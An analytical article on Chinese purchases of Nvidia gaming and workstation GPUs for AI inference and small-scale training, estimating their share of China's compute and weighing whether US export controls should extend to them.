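Chinese companies have still bought far more of these cards than IAPS's ten-year totals suggest. According to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware, they bought more than 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs in a year. Most were RTX 5090s or the workstation models RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000. The number is approximate because it comes from industry insiders.

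The buyers use the cards for simpler work such as prefilling, in which a model processes a prompt before answering. Many also prefer CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to Huawei's equivalent.

If every card had the RTX 5090's 16-bit speed and all 3.5 million Chinese chips were as fast as a 910C, the cards would add about 8 percent to the computing power from domestic production. If the average Chinese chip is half as fast as a 910C, the cards would add about 16 percent. Both figures are below the 20 percent that IAPS gave as the likely maximum, although including faster workstation cards would raise them.

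Demand has since moved further toward workstation cards. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s for about $35 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. One source said Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of the orders, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a reported plan to make 3 million cards worldwide in 2027, unless Nvidia intends to sell most of them elsewhere. None of the companies has confirmed the orders.

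To stay outside the export controls, a workstation card needs a TPP below 4,800, which limits it to 300 TFLOPS in BF16. At about $11,400, these cards therefore provide at most 80 percent of the arithmetic per dollar of an H100 at $30,000. The buyers are probably paying for a legal supply and for the card's 84 GB of memory, slightly more than an H100 has.

Nvidia normally has an incentive to keep its cheaper cards poor at large AI jobs, so that companies buy server accelerators. IAPS had warned that this incentive could reverse if the cheaper cards became the only way to sell into China's AI market. The RTX Pro 5500 fits that scenario better than any gaming card does.

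China's government has also limited purchases, reportedly blocking imports of the RTX 5090 D v2, the version with 24 GB of memory. Jon Peddie Research considers the ban incoherent because Nvidia had already reduced the card's AI performance. Anyone stockpiling cards through legal imports therefore needs permission from both the Chinese and US governments.

### Reconditioned cards

When IAPS did its study, news reports already described Chinese workshops that reconditioned gaming cards for data centers, and resellers that hoarded the cards. The leaked video covered by Tom's Hardware appears to show the same trade on an industrial scale, with workers converting new RTX 5090s for use in servers. Nvidia doesn't officially sell that card in China.

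The article guesses that workshops convert thousands of cards a day but gives no count. Even 1,000 a day would come to 365,000 a year, more than a third of the Financial Times' total for all gaming and workstation cards. Photos of this trade may also be unreliable. Digitec's *Are AI companies buying gaming graphics cards by the pallet now?* (2026) examined photos of RTX 5090s supposedly waiting to go into AI servers and suspected that one was AI-generated, though another looked authentic.

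The trade in modified cards is probably real, since they would have little appeal to gamers. But there is no public evidence that reconditioned cards have been used to train a leading model. Digitec points out that the card has enough memory to run models, which is a more likely use.

### What universities and the military order

Server accelerators appear in Chinese procurement records much more often than gaming cards. WireScreen, which collects data on Chinese businesses, covers more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025 in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). More than 540 of them name a specific accelerator. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The main findings don't mention any gaming card.

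Some Chinese universities order gaming cards alongside server accelerators. WireScreen (2026) reports that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for RTX 5090s as well as A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026, but it did not establish whether the chips arrived. Shanghai Maritime University issued a tender for ten RTX 4090s and two A800s for a project on controlling a container terminal remotely. C4ADS flagged that tender because the university has supplied a ship design institute owned by a state defense manufacturer.

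A much larger plan, a tender for a data center in Urumqi, called for 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, more than 8,000 H200 server accelerators and 4,500 servers with Huawei chips, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The RTX 4090s would have made up about 60 percent of the Nvidia GPUs but provided only a fifth of their combined computing power. The tender is not evidence that anyone delivered the chips.

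There is less evidence of military orders for gaming cards. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes a notice from China's Central Military Commission under a heading that mentions "4090 services", but gives details only of a server with eight H100s. Another military request was for four RTX 6000 workstation cards for a decision-support system, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*.

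All these counts are incomplete. C4ADS (2026) says its figures almost certainly understate the flow of restricted chips, because it counted only chips named in documents. Gaming cards are even easier to miss, since a unit can buy a few from a shop without a public tender.

### Jobs that need only a few cards

Many of the Chinese military's AI orders are small. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 military purchase records from 2020 and found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips, about four per contract. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

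Nobody trains a frontier model on that schedule, but many of the buyers want to run a model that a company has already trained. McFaul and Bresnick report in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that a military laboratory requested 16 H100s in May 2025 for research using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and an Alibaba model with 32 billion. In BF16 the two models take up 204 GB, so a server with eight RTX 5090s could hold both. The laboratory didn't need H100s just to use the models, although H100s would run them faster and serve more users.

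Server accelerators suit larger models better even for this work. Three of the requests that Neowin describes were for at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fits in the 768 GB of memory on eight H20s but would need at least 21 RTX 5090s, spread over three servers.

Small models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to fit on one gaming card matched frontier models from about seven months earlier on several benchmarks. It cautions that developers may tune small models for benchmarks, so the real lag could be longer.

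Gaming cards can also process large batches of requests cheaply. Doubleword, which sells such a service, claims to produce text on RTX 5090s at half the cost of H100s by using pipeline parallelism on many requests at once. This increases total output but doesn't make any single answer faster. The claim predates the recent price increases.

Fine-tuning and training small models, as in the RoundPipe and Puro-2B experiments, fall in the same category. Export controls on server accelerators do little to stop universities or armies from doing work on this scale.

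An Nvidia spokesman said that China's military doesn't depend on the company's chips because China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument, and hundreds of military requests for American chips suggest that the army does have a use for them. But McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the documents don't show how many such chips the military uses.

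They also argue that limits on server accelerators affect the military indirectly. The army wants models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies, and those companies need large clusters to train them. A military unit could run the finished model on a few gaming cards, but the model would be weaker if the limits had slowed the companies' progress.

### Whether to restrict gaming cards

IAPS recommends that BIS keep separating data center chips from other chips for now, because designers could find ways around every technical definition proposed so far. It also recommends that BIS track where gaming cards go and deny license exceptions both to organizations on its restricted lists and for any future gaming card well suited to large AI jobs. Exporters would have to check their customers before BIS granted an exception. IAPS describes BIS as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools, and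 supported the agency's request to raise its budget from $191 million to $223 million.

Nvidia and other manufacturers could help keep gaming cards out of data centers by voiding warranties, refusing support, and making the cards less suitable for use there. Nvidia already does some of this, with limited success. For example, a workshop that rebuilds new cards is evidently willing to lose the warranty.

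An earlier restriction on gaming cards had a similar result. When cryptocurrency miners were buying up the cards, Nvidia sold versions that mined Ethereum more slowly. According to Digitec, users had largely defeated the restriction by 2022, but it made the cards less attractive to large miners for almost a year.

The recommendations on license exceptions would also not cover most of the current trade. Workstation cards like the RTX Pro 5500 don't need an exception, so BIS can't stop their export by refusing one. It would have to change the exemption itself, perhaps by adding a memory limit. A limit between the RTX 5090's 32 GB and the RTX Pro 5500's 84 GB would affect almost no gaming cards.

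For frontier training, there is a strong case for leaving gaming cards out of the controls. The cards are inefficient in large clusters, are no longer cheap, and add little to the chips that China makes, smuggles or rents. Tracking millions of them would take staff away from investigating smuggled server accelerators, which have supplied far more computing power. Nvidia also complains that the existing rules are outdated and still cover gaming products released nearly five years ago.

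The best argument for restricting these cards is that a company that answers customers' questions on a million of them, which are cheaper, can use more of its server accelerators for training. If those cards add 8 to 16 percent to domestic chip production, the gain is modest but would still help a company short of chips. Large purchases of workstation cards account for much of that gain, so BIS would do better to restrict those purchases before the cards people buy for games.
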